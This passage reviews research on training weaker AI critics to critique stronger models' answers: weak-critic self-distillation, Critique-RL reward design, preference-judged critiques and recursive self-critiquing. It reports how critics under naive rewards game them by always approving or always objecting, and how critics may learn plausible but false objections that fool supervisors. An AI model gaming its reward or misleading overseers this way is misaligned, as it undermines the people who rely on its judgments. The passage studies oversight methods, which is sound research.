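A critique could help a stronger model correct itself, rather than help a person reach a verdict. Researchers have often studied weak supervision by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have the weaker model criticise the stronger one's answers. They argue that a remark like "check the boundary case" can help even if the critic couldn't solve the problem.

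The researchers first tested this without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one wrote a critique, and the strong model revised its answer. GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. For the last column, they took a critique that had led the model to change a correct answer to an incorrect one and reused it for the model's other answers to the same question. With 16 tries, a question counts as solved if any of the 16 final answers is correct.

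| Test | Tries | No critique | Critique of each answer | Reused harmful critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.51 | 51.99 | 51.52 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.84 | 90.40 | 83.33 |
| IFEval | 1 | 61.61 | 72.11 | 68.29 |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.82 | 90.76 | 87.99 |
| AIME | 1 | 71.67 | 75.00 | – |
| AIME | 16 | 86.67 | 90.00 | – |

The weaker model solved only 40 percent of the AIME problems by itself, so it is interesting that its critiques helped at all. But the gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. On GPQA the gain is small with one try and larger with 16. The 16 tries are useful only if somebody knows which answer is right, and switching between answer options also makes it more likely that one of them is correct.

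The IFEval gain is large, but most of it may not come from the critiques. Even with the harmful critiques, the strong model scored almost seven points higher with one try than it did with no critique. It probably benefits just from looking at its answer again. The researchers didn't test this by having it revise without a critique.

They then trained the strong model to do without the critic. Each round works like this:

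1. The strong model writes eight answers to every question.
2. The weak model criticises each one.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. The trainer keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model trains on its original answers, with a copy of itself that sees the critique as the teacher, as in the self-distillation of Hong and colleagues.

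New rounds use new answers, so the critiques follow the model's current mistakes.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.60 to 68.69 percent by the end of training. The result on GPQA, a set of science questions, is much weaker. After training on 129 of the questions, accuracy on another 121 rose from 38.22 to a peak of 42.67 percent but ended at 39.26. The peak is a gain of about five questions, and it overstates the improvement because it is the best of ten rounds, chosen by looking at the test results.

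The tasks had known answers or requirements that software could check, and the method needs these answers or requirements to decide which critiques to keep. This undermines the paper's claim to study cases where reliable labels are unavailable. A trainer who can check the revised answers can also check the original ones and use ordinary outcome reward. Step 4 also doesn't prove that a critique helped, because the original answer may already have been correct.

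Jin and colleagues present criticism as a better use of a weak model than labelling, but their training results compare the strong model only with itself before training. Weak critiques may well be better than weak labels, but this experiment can't establish that, because they didn't train another copy on the weak model's answers, or one with outcome reward.

### Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces

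A trainer can also use the revised answer to reward the critic. *Critique-RL*, from Fudan University and ByteDance, examines this carefully. A fixed model, the actor, answers a mathematics problem. The critic says whether the answer is correct and explains what to change, and the actor revises it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first compared three rewards based on the correctness of the actor's answers:

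| Original answer | Revised answer | Correctness reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these rewards taught the critic to distinguish right answers from wrong ones reliably, because each made it better at recognising one kind and worse at recognising the other. The correctness and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious, so the actor kept its right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more mistakes but also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

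An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 percent of the actor's answers are right, and the critic can't tell which. The actor keeps any answer the critic approves. When the critic objects, the actor corrects 40 percent of its wrong answers but makes half of its right ones wrong. Approving everything leaves 70 percent of the answers right, while objecting to everything leaves 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 47 percent right, so the critic gets a higher correctness reward by approving everything.

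Under the correction reward, approving everything earns an average of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and objecting to everything earns 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the critic gains by objecting even though this makes the final answers much worse. In both cases, a critic can raise its reward by always giving the same verdict, without learning to recognise mistakes.

Xi and colleagues fix this by training the critic in two stages. The first uses an outcome reward, given only when the critic's verdict on the original answer is correct. The second combines the correctness reward for the revision with a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and adds a penalty that keeps the critic close to its first-stage version.

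The next table shows results for models with seven billion parameters. The comparison critic learned only from revisions, using a method from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That method originally tested revised programs by running them. Where a critic was used, each cell gives the accuracy of the revised answers, followed by the accuracy of the critic's verdicts.

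| Test | No critic | Reward from revisions only | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.74 | 53.86 / 71.42 | 58.40 / 85.20 |
| GSM8K | 75.66 | 81.35 / 83.44 | 87.72 / 90.43 |
| AQuA | 63.39 | 64.96 / 71.66 | 65.75 / 78.09 |

Critique-RL did better on all three tests, especially in its verdicts. The two critics also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a test within Critique-RL better isolates the cause. With a smaller model, removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy on MATH from 82.8 to 77.7 percent, but lowered the accuracy of revised answers only from 48.6 to 47.3 percent. A wrong verdict doesn't always spoil the revised answer, because the actor doesn't have to follow the critique. Wrong verdicts would do more harm to a person who uses the critic to decide which answers to trust.

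The researchers also paired the 7B critic with a 72B actor, which is closer to supervising a stronger system, and the critic did poorly. On TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, the actor alone answered 21.38 percent of the questions correctly. The critic trained only on revisions gave a correct verdict on 21.13 percent of the answers, about what it would have scored by approving them all.

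Critique-RL raised the critic's accuracy at judging answers to 46.63 percent, but a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 79 percent of the time. After revision, the actor's accuracy was 23.50 percent. The critic's poor verdicts aren't surprising, because it had trained on easier problems from other datasets. Still, the results show that a critic can slightly raise a stronger model's score even when it often misjudges which answers are wrong.

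### When nothing can check the revision

Critique-RL needs a way to check whether the revised answer is correct, but only during training. There is no such check for essays, summaries and advice, so researchers usually have another model judge the revision.

Xi and colleagues tried this with news summaries. A conventional reward model scored the summaries before and after revision, and the critic learned both to predict the first score and to raise the second. Its average prediction error fell from 2.77 to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored 20.81, compared with 19.94 when an untrained critic guided the revision. But the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the critic learned what that model scores highly, and people may or may not agree that the summaries improved.

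*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it also includes human judgments. For each critique, an actor model writes five revisions, and a large Qwen model compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order. The critique's reward is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win. Six wins, two ties and two losses give a reward of 0.7.

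They trained critics on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. In a human evaluation of 200 answers, people preferred the revisions guided by the trained critic 49 percent of the time and those guided by its untrained version 26.5 percent of the time. A model's preferences can evidently replace a correctness test well enough to produce revisions that people like, at least on tasks they can judge.

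The training also made the critic better at choosing between answers. On RewardBench, which tests such choices, an 8B critic rose from 69.7 to 77.6 percent, and four other critics improved too. In Critique-RL, rewards from revisions failed to teach good verdicts, but those verdicts required deciding whether an answer was correct, which choosing the better of two answers does not. The large judge's preferences may also have taught the critic more about quality than a right-or-wrong reward could.

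The same study shows that a critique can impress readers more than it helps a model revise an answer, which is a reason not to reward critiques simply because people like them. The trained critic's critiques were preferred to those of a much larger untrained model 66 percent of the time, and the larger model's were preferred 15.5 percent of the time. For the revisions based on those critiques, the figures were 43 and 23.5 percent.

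Rewarding revisions avoids that problem, but the judge can still choose the wrong revision. In the city report, a critic might ask for a clearer summary and some charts. The revised report would look better and probably win the comparison, but its forecast would still leave out pension costs. If the judge can't tell that those costs belong there, a critique pointing out the omission gets no more reward than one asking for charts, and perhaps less.

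### Extended reach or inherited blind spots

The case for critiques is strongest when people lack the time or attention to find a fault but can understand it once it is pointed out. In the summary experiment, critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed, and CriticGPT found serious problems in answers that annotators had rated flawless. A critic can also learn on tasks with known answers and then work on other tasks, as CriticGPT did to some extent. A weak critic can still be useful if it catches one thing that the stronger model missed.

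The opposing view is that this training can't teach a critic to report faults its supervisor can't recognise. The critic learns to stop making correct but obscure objections that people reject, and to repeat plausible but false ones that they accept. This would also affect the expert-rated error reports and the occasional expert comments in earlier experiments, though to a lesser degree because experts miss less. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could harm a model trained on them.

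A critic may also share blind spots with the model it reviews. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, is part of the same Codex model that writes the code. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to put some problems into words, however well it has been trained to write critiques.

One response is to have another critic examine the objection. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that people could supervise systems beyond their own ability by judging chains of critiques. Its experiments, with people and models in both roles, support the idea.

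For the city report, a second critic might identify and quote the accounting rule that covers pension costs, and the councillor could look it up. This helps when she needs more information to assess an objection, but not when the first critic didn't mention an omission.
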